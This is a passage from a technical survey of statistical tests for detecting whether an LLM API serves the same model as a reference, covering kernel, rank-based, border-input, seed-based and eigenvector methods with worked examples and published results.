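Finally, they compared images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the input and the image as the output. There are only ten digits, so an exact-match kernel on the input was enough. When the conditional distributions were equal, the test rejected equality at close to the nominal 5% rate at all three levels. When one sample favoured brighter images, power approached 100% as the samples grew, with no visible difference between levels.

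### A test based on nearest neighbours

Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, estimate level 1 without a regression or a bandwidth for the prompts. Their test needs one response from each model to every prompt. For each prompt x_i, the tester finds the set N(i) of the r prompts with the closest embeddings and averages the products H_ij:

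T_NN = (1/(nr)) Σ_i Σ_{j∈N(i)} H_ij

If the neighbours of each prompt x_i are close enough that the models differ on them in almost the same way as on x_i, the average of H_ij is close to ‖δ(x_i)‖², so T_NN estimates the squared CMMD at level 1. For a fixed r, computing T_NN takes time roughly proportional to n log n, so it is practical for much larger sets of prompts than ridge regression is.

Under the null hypothesis, the products for different pairs of prompts have mean zero and are uncorrelated. Their squares therefore give a simple estimate of the variance, with an extra count for pairs of prompts that are each other's neighbours. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that T_NN divided by its estimated standard error approaches a standard normal distribution, so a test at α = 0.05 rejects when the ratio falls outside ±1.96. Their proof allows r to stay fixed or to grow extremely slowly, at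 a rate below n^(1/44). Some of their experiments use 120 neighbours with 1,000 observations, so support for the normal approximation there comes from simulations.

A tester who sends every prompt to both models can avoid the approximation. The within-prompt shuffle reverses the signs of the products as before, and the neighbours don't change because they depend only on the prompts. This gives a valid p-value for any number of neighbours.

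Another version suits an auditor who can run a reference model locally but has to pay for each call to an API:

1. Send each prompt to the API once and to the reference model M + 1 times.
2. Set aside one reference response to each prompt as the standard for comparison.
3. Compute the statistic between the standard responses and the API's responses.
4. Compute it again with each of the M remaining sets of reference responses in place of the API's.
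5. Let b be the number of these M statistics that are at least as large in absolute value as the API's. The p-value is (b + 1)/(M + 1).

The API answers each prompt only once. If it serves the reference model, its responses are interchangeable with any of the M sets, so the false-positive rate is at most α at any sample size. At α = 0.05, Chatterjee and colleagues guarantee that power approaches 100% in large samples if M is at least 20.

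The result still depends on which reference responses the tester drew. A "derandomized" version reduces this dependence by averaging H_ij over many reference responses, but it uses a normal approximation in place of the finite-sample guarantee.

Chatterjee and colleagues measured false-positive rates in simulations with 500 runs per setting. In a classification task with 100 observations and 15 or 25 neighbours, the single-response test rejected a true null hypothesis 3.2–6.6% of the time and the derandomized test 4.0–5.4%. In a second task, with three-dimensional inputs and 50 to 250 observations, the resampling test rejected 4.8–7.0% of the time. Its average over the ten settings was 6.0%, above the theoretical limit of 5%. With this many runs, the excess is hard to attribute to chance, so the simulation code may not exactly match the stated procedure.

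They also checked whether image classifiers were calibrated, meaning that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. In this conditional comparison, the input is the predicted probability, and the two responses are the true class and a class drawn at random with that probability. With 1,000 test images, the test rejected calibration in all 100 repetitions for a network that distinguished birds from cats. After the researchers corrected the network's probabilities, the rejection rate fell to 5–8%. For cats and dogs, the rate after correction was 13–17%, but this may reflect remaining miscalibration rather than false positives.

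The experiment whose inputs most resemble prompt embeddings used simulated galaxy images of 20 × 20 pixels, or 400 numbers each. It compared a simulator with a neural network trained to imitate it, and the test's power increased with the number of images and neighbours. But the images varied only in the galaxy's angle and elongation, so close neighbours were easy to find. User prompts may vary in many more ways, so the nearest available prompt may be quite different.

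### Kernel smoothing and the local bootstrap

Yan and Zhang let the two samples come from different inputs. In place of similarities, their main measure uses distances between responses. At a given prompt x, the squared conditional energy distance is

CED²(x) = 2E‖Y − W‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖ − E‖W − W′‖

where Y and Y′ are independent responses from P(·|x), and W and W′ from Q(·|x). It is zero only if the two distributions are equal. A second version replaces the distances with a response kernel and gives the squared MMD at x. Both need numerical responses, so a tester would first have to convert text into vectors.

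To estimate these averages, Yan and Zhang weight each response by how close its input is to x. They integrate the result over x with weights f_P(x)²f_Q(x)², where f_P and f_Q are the densities of the two samples' inputs. These weights cancel the density estimates that would otherwise appear in denominators, but they heavily favour common inputs. If both samples have the same density, an input with half the density of another gets a sixteenth of the weight, whereas at CMMD level 1 it gets half.

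Yan and Zhang compute the p-value with a local bootstrap. The tester keeps the inputs fixed and draws a new response for each one from the combined responses of both samples, choosing those with nearby inputs more often. Both samples then have the same estimated conditional distribution, as the null hypothesis requires. Recomputing the statistic on many such datasets shows how large it gets by chance. The procedure is approximate because a new response may come from a similar input rather than the same one.

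Yan and Zhang ran 1,000 simulations per setting with a single numerical input, which had a different distribution in each sample. At a nominal level of 5%, the false-positive rates ranged from 3.6% to 6.0%. Power depended strongly on the kind of difference, as the table shows for 50 and 100 observations per sample.

| Difference between the samples | Energy distance, 50 | Energy distance, 100 | Gaussian kernel, 50 | Gaussian kernel, 100 |
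|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the input doubled | 73% | 96% | 73% | 96% |
| Average response shifted by 1 | 69% | 95% | 61% | 93% |
| Variance four times as large, at every input | 32% | 66% | 60% | 90% |
| Variance twice as large | 14% | 28% | 23% | 49% |

The kernel version was much better at detecting changes in variance, and the energy distance was slightly better at detecting a shift in the average. The energy distance could therefore easily miss a change that makes a model's responses more varied without moving their average.

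These results don't carry over easily to prompts. The number of operations grows with the fourth power of the total sample size, so two samples of 100 require on the order of 1.6 billion operations. Smoothing also introduces a bias, which Yan and Zhang show is not negligible relative to the random error in their statistic when the input has four or more dimensions.

The test described so far is global, giving one answer for all inputs. To look for local differences, which appear only in some range of inputs, Yan and Zhang split a dataset of engine exhaust measurements, 39 at low compression and 49 at high compression, at a fuel-mixture setting of 0.95. The p-values for a difference in emissions were about 0.02 below that setting and about 0.54 above it. But they chose the setting after noticing the pattern in a plot of the same data, so the small p-values overstate the evidence. A later version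 of the paper, by Yan, Li and Zhang, covers both local and global tests.

### When similar prompts mislead

Combining prompts helps only if the models differ in similar ways on prompts with similar embeddings. "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?" differ by one digit, so an embedding of their wording may place them close together. If their similarity is 0.95, the joint squared MMD is 0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, a twentieth of its value with an exact-match kernel. The nearest-neighbour test has the same weakness, because in a large set of such questions the positive and negative products cancel if half of each number's neighbours are prime and half are composite.

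In theory, the similarity of the two questions does not affect level 1, since their average squared MMD is 1.28 regardless. It does affect the ridge estimate, because regularisation shrinks the difference along each direction by the factor σ_i/(σ_i + λ). The direction that separates the two questions has an eigenvalue of (1 − 0.95)/2 = 0.025, so λ = 0.1 shrinks the difference to a fifth of its true size. The estimated squared CMMD at level 1 then approaches 0.051 instead of 1.28, and more responses do not help unless λ also falls.

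Regularisation also weakens the advantage of level 0 for rare prompts. With an exact-match kernel, the eigenvalue of a prompt is its probability. For the prompt with probability 0.01, λ = 0.1 shrinks the estimated difference to 0.01/0.11, or 9% of its true size, so the squared CMMD at level 0 is about 0.008 instead of 1. For the digit images, Moskvichev and colleagues set λ to n^(−1/4), so λ is 0.1 at 10,000 responses and reaches 0.01 at 100 million.

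A valid shuffle controls the false positive rate for settings chosen in advance, but not if the tester tries several embeddings, bandwidths or numbers of neighbours and reports the smallest p-value. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the output of two wind turbines in 2007–2008, given wind speed and other conditions. The p-value was 0.115 with 20 neighbours, 0.124 with 30 and 0.037 with 40, so the conclusion at α = 0.05 depended on the number of neighbours, which has no obviously correct value. The tester should fix such choices beforehand, make them on separate data, or use the largest statistic over all the settings and recompute that maximum for every shuffle.

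None of these three papers reports an experiment on language models. Of the kernel tests covered so far, only the one by Gao and colleagues, which uses an exact-match prompt kernel and repeated responses, has been tried on them. PromptSplit also uses kernels on prompts and responses, but it uses them to find the prompts on which models disagree. The within-prompt shuffle would control false positives for language models as it does elsewhere, but the power of smooth prompt kernels on real prompts is unknown. Before relying on a negative result, a tester should make known changes to a model, as Gao and colleagues did, and check that the chosen embedding and bandwidth can detect them.

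## Tests that use a reference model's probabilities

Smooth prompt kernels get information from a single response per prompt by comparing it with responses to similar prompts, which fails when the models differ in opposite ways on those prompts. If an auditor can run the reference model, P, on local hardware, extra reference responses require only computing time, so the auditor can draw enough of them to see how P responds to each prompt separately. The auditor can also read the probability that P gives to every token of any text, including text from the API. The API's model, Q, returns only text.

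### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test for this setting and presented it at ICLR 2026 in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. It works as follows:

1. Send each of n prompts to the API once and to the reference model m times.
2. Score every response using the reference model's probabilities.
3. For each prompt, find the share of reference scores that lie below the API's score. This is the rank of the API's response.
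4. Test whether the n ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The score measures how unexpected a response is under the reference model. At each position, the model's probabilities rank the vocabulary from most to least likely token. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the response's tokens. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, because log 1 = 0. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including the log-probability of the response, and chose this one because it best separated a model's responses from those of its altered versions.

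To see why the ranks are uniform when the models are equal, suppose P answers "Is 91 prime?" with no 80% of the time and yes 20% of the time. No scores 0 and yes scores log 2, or 0.69. Now divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment for each score, in increasing order, with lengths equal to the probabilities under P. No gets the segment from 0 to 0.8, and yes gets the segment from 0.8 to 1. The API's answer selects a segment, and the rank is a random point inside it:

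r = Pr(S < s) + U · Pr(S = s)

s is the API's score, S is the score of a random response from P, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If Q equals P, the API selects each segment with a probability equal to its length, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Q instead answers yes half the time, half the ranks fall in the top fifth of the interval.

The argument holds for every prompt, so under the null hypothesis all the ranks come from the same uniform distribution and the tester can pool them. The distributions of raw responses and raw scores vary by prompt. For example, a score of 0.69 may be common for a request to write a story and rare for a question about arithmetic.

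The tester estimates the two probabilities from the m reference responses. If a of them score lower than the API's response and b tie with it, the rank is (a + U·b)/m. A made-up example with five prompts and m = 100 shows the calculation.

| Prompt | Average reference score | API score | Lower | Tied | U | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 62 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 72 | 0 | – | 0.72 |
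| 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 81 | 0 | – | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 88 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 97 | 0 | – | 0.97 |

The API's raw scores cover much the same range as the reference scores, but all five ranks are above 0.6. Zhu and colleagues measure this imbalance with the Cramér–von Mises statistic

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

where r_(i) is the i-th smallest rank. It compares the sorted ranks with evenly spaced values, here 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The result is 0.64, and the 5% cut-off for five ranks is about 0.45, so the test rejects.

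The estimated ranks are only approximately uniform, because without ties they are limited to the m + 1 values 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. This raises the expected value of ω² by about 2% with 100 prompts and 100 reference responses to each, and would double it with 10,000 prompts and the same m. Counting the API's response among the ties, which gives (a + U·(b + 1))/(m + 1), makes the ranks exactly uniform for any m.

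### Differences that leave the ranks uniform

Pooling the ranks can hide differences that cancel across prompts. Suppose the reference model gives its top answer 80% of the time on every prompt, while the API gives that answer every time on medical prompts and 60% of the time on coding prompts. The share of ranks in the top fifth of the interval is then 0% for medical prompts and 40% for coding prompts. If the test has equal numbers of each, the pooled share is 20%, the same as if the models were equal, so more prompts would not reveal the difference.

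Under the null hypothesis, the ranks are also independent of the prompts. A tester who suspects the topic matters can therefore test the medical and coding ranks separately, with α = 0.025 for each, provided they choose the groups in advance.

The test can also miss a difference on a single prompt. Zhu and colleagues show that uniform ranks imply equal response distributions if every response has its own score, but average log-rank can give different responses the same score. For example, a top-ranked token followed by a second-ranked token scores the same as a second-ranked token followed by a top-ranked one. If Q replaces one of these responses with the other, the ranks stay uniform.

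### Power with 100 API calls

Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, giving each test 100 API calls per trial. The rank test used 100 prompts from WildChat once each, and the MMD test used 10 prompts ten times each. Responses had at most 30 tokens. Zhu and colleagues also applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the pooled raw scores. This test compares two sets of numbers by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

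They simulated providers that replace a share of the responses, measured power at shares from 0 to 1, and took the area under the curve. A test that always detected any replacement would have an area of 1, and one that rejected 5% of the time at every share would have an area of 0.05. The table shows the results for quantized models.

| Model and precision | Rank test | MMD test | Pooled raw scores |
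|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The rank test did best on all three 4-bit models, though its lead on Llama was slight. No test could reliably detect the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Excluding those two versions, the rank test beat the MMD test in six of eight comparisons on programming and mathematics prompts.

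Larger changes were easier to detect. When the simulated provider added a hidden system prompt meant to disable the model's safety training, the area was 0.86–0.90 for the rank test and 0.75–0.82 for the MMD test. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful answers. The rank test had the largest area in every case and detected changes within the first pass through the data. It also did best overall when they substituted one of five open models for another.

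These comparisons favour the rank test in some ways. The rank test used 10,000 reference responses per trial, and generating them takes some compute, though not much for an auditor with suitable hardware. The MMD test compared characters, which Gao and colleagues found gave less power than comparing tokens in their experiments.

Both tests lose power quickly as the share of replaced responses falls. If a share q of the responses comes from another model, the rank distribution's distance from uniform is proportional to q. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when this distance is small, the number of prompts needed for a given power grows with its inverse square. The auditor therefore needs about 100 times as many prompts if the provider replaces a tenth of the responses instead of all of them. Asking each prompt only once lets the auditor use ordinary user prompts, which is useful because a provider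 may treat recognisable test queries differently.

The researchers also tested commercial endpoints, using copies of the same models on a different graphics processor as controls.

| Model and source | Rank test rejects | MMD test rejects | Pooled raw scores reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, control | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral, control | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, control | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
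| Llama, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Mistral, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% | 0.8% |

The test on pooled raw scores rejects the controls far less than 5% of the time. Like the whole-pair shuffle on shared prompts, it is too conservative because it treats variation between prompts as noise. The other tests reject some controls more than 5% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 500 trials. Either they detect slight effects of the hardware, or their false-positive rates are too high.

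The Hugging Face endpoint omitted a space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character and made the MMD test reject every time. Restoring the space lowered the test's rejection rate to 21.1%.

### Prompts on which a model is nearly undecided

Token probabilities also explain why some prompts are especially sensitive to small changes in the model. If only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by g, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), where T is the sampling temperature. The table shows the effect of a model update that increases g by 0.01.

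| Temperature T | g rises from 0 to 0.01 | g rises from 1 to 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Chauvin and colleagues describe this with a signal-to-noise ratio. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a small change Δ in g, its square is

p(1 − p) · (Δ/T)²

At an exact tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers, but Chauvin and colleagues found many and attribute them to logit rounding and variation between runs.

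Chauvin summarizes the resulting test in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, and the 2026 paper behind it gives the details. The tester sends thousands of very short prompts to an endpoint three times each at temperature zero and keeps the border inputs, which are the prompts that do not always produce the same first token. The tester then samples several of them 50 times to record a baseline, and later samples them again to check for a change. The test needs neither a reference model nor probabilities, because it compares the endpoint's outputs with its own earlier ones.

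The later check uses five border inputs with three responses to each. The statistic is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between token shares), averaged over the five inputs. If the baseline is an even split between two tokens and the model now always picks one of them, the distance is 0.5 on every input.

An unchanged model can produce the same result by chance. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses all match a quarter of the time, so this happens on all five prompts in one check out of 4⁵ = 1,024. An auditor who checks hourly would see this about nine times a year, so a single alarm is not enough evidence of a change.

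Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the border-input test on altered versions of nine open models. It separated altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The MMD test at temperature zero reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The border-input test still had an AUC of 0.87 for models fine-tuned for a single step. Their earlier log-probability method costs even less but works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities.

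Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs. They found them on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The search can fail on an endpoint that hides the model's reasoning, because the tester never sees the first token. A border input for one model is no more likely than other prompts to be a border input for a different model, so each model needs its own search.

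They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this criterion. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Monitoring these endpoints hourly would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

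### Fixing the random seed

The rank test has to allow for the randomness in Q's responses. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of it by also conditioning on the sampling seed, the number that determines a computer's random draws. Many serving systems sample by adding random noise to the logits and choosing the token with the highest total:

token = the i that maximises z_i + T·g_i

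where z_i is the logit of token i and g_i is noise from the Gumbel distribution. This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. Once the seed is known, so is the noise, and a verifier with the reference model can work out which token the provider should have produced.

Suppose T = 1, the logits are 2.0 for "no" and 1.0 for "yes", and the seed gives noise of 0.1 for "no" and 1.4 for "yes". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the correct token is "yes", although "no" is more likely across seeds. The method, called Token-DiFR, assigns a score of zero if the provider returns "yes" and 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 if it returns "no". The verifier caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with scores from trusted hardware, which set the tolerance for harmless numerical differences.

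More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider followed the specification. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 output tokens, whereas a single trial of the rank test uses up to 3,000. The verifier doesn't have to generate responses, because the reference model can process the provider's whole text in one pass.

This test is stricter than the conditional null hypothesis requires. A provider that samples from the right distribution with the wrong seed would fail, even though P(·|x) and Q(·|x) are equal. The tolerance can also hide small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of graphics processor as legitimate for running Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became harder to detect.

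Providers seldom share their seeds, but at temperature zero the noise term disappears, so the auditor does not need one. Auditors can therefore already use Token-DiFR on open-weight models served through ordinary APIs, though temperature-zero queries cannot show whether the provider samples correctly at higher temperatures. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal activations and needs only two output tokens to detect 4-bit quantization with the same AUC. However, the provider must send those activations, and the method does not check sampling.

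### Probabilities from both models

If the tester can read probabilities from both models, neither has to generate anything. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, start from a fixed list of N prompts with written responses, (x_s, y_s). A model's conditional log-likelihood vector is the list of its values log P(y_s|x_s). For two models, let

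d_s = log P(y_s|x_s) − log Q(y_s|x_s)

Half the variance of d_s over the list approximates the KL divergence between P(·|x) and Q(·|x), averaged over prompts and using natural logarithms. The formula squares each deviation from the mean, so opposite differences on separate prompts do not cancel.

The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that produced the written responses. If P answers yes with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.6, and the responses come from P, half the variance is 0.0206, close to the true divergence of 0.0204. For the two prime questions on which P and Q usually give opposite answers, half the variance is 0.87, but the true divergence is 1.76.

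Oyama and colleagues used the vectors to map 552 public models, and families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral formed coherent regions. The vectors provide a distance, not a p-value. Sampling noise in the responses doesn't affect this distance, since both models score the same text. The distance does depend on which responses are on the list, because two models may assign similar probabilities to those responses and different probabilities to others. The method usually can't be applied to black-box APIs, because it needs the probability of every token in a given response, including unlikely ones.

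| Method | Access to the reference model | Access to the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-based uniformity test | Many responses and the order of token probabilities | One text response per prompt |
| Border inputs | None | First tokens from repeated queries, before and after a possible change |
| Token-DiFR | Logits for the other model's text | Text, with a known seed and sampling method or at temperature zero |
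| Activation-DiFR | Internal activations | Text and compressed activations |
| Conditional log-likelihood vectors | Probabilities of fixed responses | Probabilities of the same responses |

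## Finding the prompts on which two models differ

The tests described so far give one result for a whole set of prompts. A developer who wants to undo a side effect, or an auditor who has to explain a finding, also needs to know which prompts produced it.

### Testing every prompt separately

If each model responds to each prompt several times, a tester can run a permutation test on each prompt, but with many prompts, some tests will reject by chance. Suppose two models differ on 20 of 200 prompts. At α = 0.05 with 80% power on those 20, the tester can expect 16 correct rejections and 180 × 0.05 = 9 false ones, so more than a third of the flagged prompts would be false alarms.

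The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which limits the probability of even one false rejection to 5%. But each p-value then has to be at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, so the tests lose power. A milder goal is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level q if the tests are independent, which is plausible when every prompt has its own separate responses. The tester sorts the M p-values, finds the largest rank i for which

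p_(i) ≤ (i/M) · q

and rejects the null hypothesis for the i prompts with the smallest p-values. The table shows a made-up example with ten prompts and q = 0.05.

| Rank i | p-value | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6–10 | above 0.20 | 0.030–0.050 |

The procedure flags the first four prompts. The third prompt's p-value is above its cut-off, but the procedure still flags it because the fourth prompt's p-value is below its own cut-off. Without a correction, the tester would flag five prompts, and with Bonferroni only two.

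Each prompt also needs enough responses. With four per model, the p-value cannot fall below 0.029. With 200 prompts, the cut-off doesn't reach 0.029 until rank 115, so the tester finds nothing unless the models differ on most prompts. With ten responses per model, the minimum p-value is about 0.00001, but a tester who draws shuffles at random needs at least 3,999 per prompt to reach the first cut-off of 0.00025.

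### Error guarantees for all prompts at once

Testing each prompt separately makes no use of responses to similar prompts. *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test* (Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) combines these responses and still gives a result for each prompt. Its guarantee holds for finite samples, whereas Yan and Zhang's local test relies on large-sample theory.

They use kernel ridge regression to estimate each model's average response features, μ̂_P(x) and μ̂_Q(x). Each estimate comes with an error bound, B_P(x) or B_Q(x), that holds at every prompt simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α_P or 1 − α_Q. The test rejects at prompt x if

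‖μ̂_P(x) − μ̂_Q(x)‖ > B_P(x) + B_Q(x)

If the models are equal at x, both estimates estimate the same quantity, so the distance between them cannot exceed the sum of their errors. A false rejection therefore requires at least one error bound to fail, which happens with probability at most α_P + α_Q. This probability limit holds for all prompts jointly, so the tester can examine any prompt in the rejection region without further correction. With a characteristic response kernel, the test compares whole response distributions.

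The bound has the form B(x) = β · σ(x), where σ(x) depends on how much data the tester has near x. With an exact-match prompt kernel and m responses to x, σ(x)² = λ/(m + λ), so σ(x) shrinks as m grows. Here λ is the regularisation parameter, which Massiani and colleagues do not multiply by n. At a prompt with no data, σ(x) is 1 and both estimates are zero, so the test cannot reject.

The factor β grows with the noise in the responses and with S, a limit on how sharply the average response can change between similar prompts. The tester has to supply S. If "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?" have a similarity of 0.95, a function that takes opposite values on them needs an S about six times as large as one that takes the same value on both. The guarantee doesn't hold if S is too low, but an S high enough for such questions widens every bound.

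Since S is unknown in practice, Massiani and colleagues estimate the thresholds with a bootstrap that they call heuristic. In their simulations, the bootstrap gave much tighter bounds than the theory and kept the false-positive rate at its nominal level. When two functions differed only in a region with few observations, the local test had more power than a global test that combines all the data into one statistic, even though they gave the global test the true input densities. These experiments used smooth synthetic functions with one or two inputs, so they are weak evidence of how the test would perform on prompt embeddings.

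### Groups of prompts from eigenvectors

PromptSplit, the method of Lotfian and colleagues, gives up error guarantees and searches for groups of related prompts. It works as follows:

1. Convert every prompt and response into a vector with an embedding model.
2. Multiply a prompt kernel by a response kernel to score the similarity of two prompt–response pairs. The product corresponds to a joint list of features φ(x, y).
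3. For each model, average the outer product of φ(x, y) with itself over all pairs. This gives the covariance matrices C_P and C_Q.
4. Subtract them: Λ = C_P − ηC_Q, where η is usually 1.
5. Find the eigenvectors of Λ with the largest eigenvalues, and list the prompts and responses that align most closely with each.

With η = 1, a large positive eigenvalue indicates a kind of pair that is more common under P, and a large negative eigenvalue indicates a kind that is more common under Q. If both kernels require exact matches, Λ is diagonal, with one entry for each possible pair, so each eigenvalue is a pair's probability under P minus its probability under Q. The eigenvalues for the two prime questions are as follows.

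| Question and answer | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97, yes | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |
| 97, no | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| 91, yes | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| 91, no | 0.45 | 0.05 | +0.40 |

Both questions stand out, although the pooled answers are identical. The squared eigenvalues sum to 0.64, which is also the joint squared MMD for this example. In general, with η = 1, the squared eigenvalues sum to the squared MMD for the square of the product kernel, so PromptSplit in effect splits a kernel distance into parts that a person can inspect.

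Computing Λ directly is impractical. If prompts and responses each have 512 features, the joint list has 262,144 entries, and Λ has that many rows and columns. Lotfian and colleagues therefore use a smaller matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. For n pairs from P and m from Q, it has four blocks:

| | Pairs from P | Pairs from Q |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from P | K_PP / n | K_PQ / √(nm) |
| Pairs from Q | −η K_PQᵀ / √(nm) | −η K_QQ / m |

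Each entry of K_PP, K_PQ and K_QQ is the prompt similarity times the response similarity for two prompt-response pairs. Finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to (n + m)³, so large samples need another shortcut.

That shortcut replaces the Gaussian kernels with r random features. For each pair, the software computes the cosine and sine of ω·e(x) + ν·e(y), where e(x) and e(y) are the embeddings and ω and ν are random vectors. Products of these features, averaged over many draws of ω and ν, reproduce the product kernel. Λ then has only r rows and columns, and the runtime grows in proportion to the number of pairs when r is fixed. Lotfian and colleagues measured these runtimes on image captions.

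| Sample size | Full kernel matrix | r = 1,000 | r = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 s | 4.2 s | 88 s |
| 10,000 | 903 s | 7.8 s | 158 s |
| 30,000 | – | 18 s | 207 s |

The abstract gives the approximation error as order 1/r², but the theorem in the paper proves something weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the exact and approximate lists of eigenvalues is at most

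√((8 + 8η²)/r) · (1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))

This bound shrinks like 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many features. With η = 1, r = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.25, well above the eigenvalues that Lotfian and colleagues report for real image models. The proof also applies an inequality for symmetric matrices to the block matrix, which is not symmetric. An experiment supports the shortcut better, because the leading groups were almost the same with 3,000 features as with 5,000.

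### What PromptSplit found

In a test with known differences, Lotfian and colleagues used 20 prompts for handwritten digits, ten for grey digits and ten for coloured ones, with 1,000 images per prompt. They used grey images for five of the coloured prompts in one dataset and coloured images for five of the grey prompts in the other. The ten leading groups matched these ten prompts.

PromptSplit includes a similar check on text, in which DeepSeek-R1 served as both models, with different constraints on its answers. The constraints changed the answers to questions about film genres and historical events but were meant to leave those on a third topic unchanged. PromptSplit found two dominant groups, one for each changed topic.

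PromptSplit compared portraits of nine occupations from two real image generators, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion XL. The nurses differed most and the judges only slightly, while the carpenters and teachers differed in apparent age or gender. The eigenvalues shown range from 0.065 down to 0.016. If the nine occupations are equally common and the prompt kernel treats them as unrelated, no eigenvalue can exceed 1/9, or about 0.11, so 0.065 is a large difference. For the same reason, a prompt with probability 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01, so PromptSplit can easily miss a difference that appears only on a rare prompt.

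The largest experiment on language models used 20,000 factual questions from NQ-Open, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 differed most on two groups of questions, one about actors and one about US presidents. Qwen answered "Morgan Freeman" to four different questions about who played or voiced a character, while Gemma named a different person each time. Gemma's answers were not always correct. It said Teri Hatcher played Kelly on *Saved by the Bell*, but Tiffani Thiessen had the part.

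PromptSplit gives no p-value, so a tester can't tell from the eigenvalues alone whether a group reflects more than chance. The tester could get a p-value by repeating a within-prompt shuffle and recomputing the largest eigenvalue each time. Based on the published runtimes, a thousand shuffles with 20,000 pairs would take about 3 hours at r = 1,000 and 52 hours at r = 3,000.

Unequal prompt distributions can also create false groups. For the two identical models whose logs contain 10% and 40% risky prompts, an ordinary prompt with an ordinary answer has probability 0.855 in the first log and 0.57 in the second. Exact-match kernels therefore produce an eigenvalue of 0.285, the difference between these probabilities, even though the models have the same response distribution for every prompt.

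PromptSplit also cannot find a difference that the embeddings do not represent. The choice of kernel matters too, because the covariance matrices contain only products of two features. If the features are the raw embeddings, a model that always gives the response vector v and one that always gives −v have the same matrix, so PromptSplit cannot tell them apart. Gaussian kernels avoid this failure, but Lotfian and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture every higher-order aspect of a model's behaviour.

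### Stating the difference in words and testing it

Someone with a list of prompts still has to work out what the prompts have in common. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use language models to write a description and then test it on new data. They compare a model before some change (P) with the same model after it (Q).

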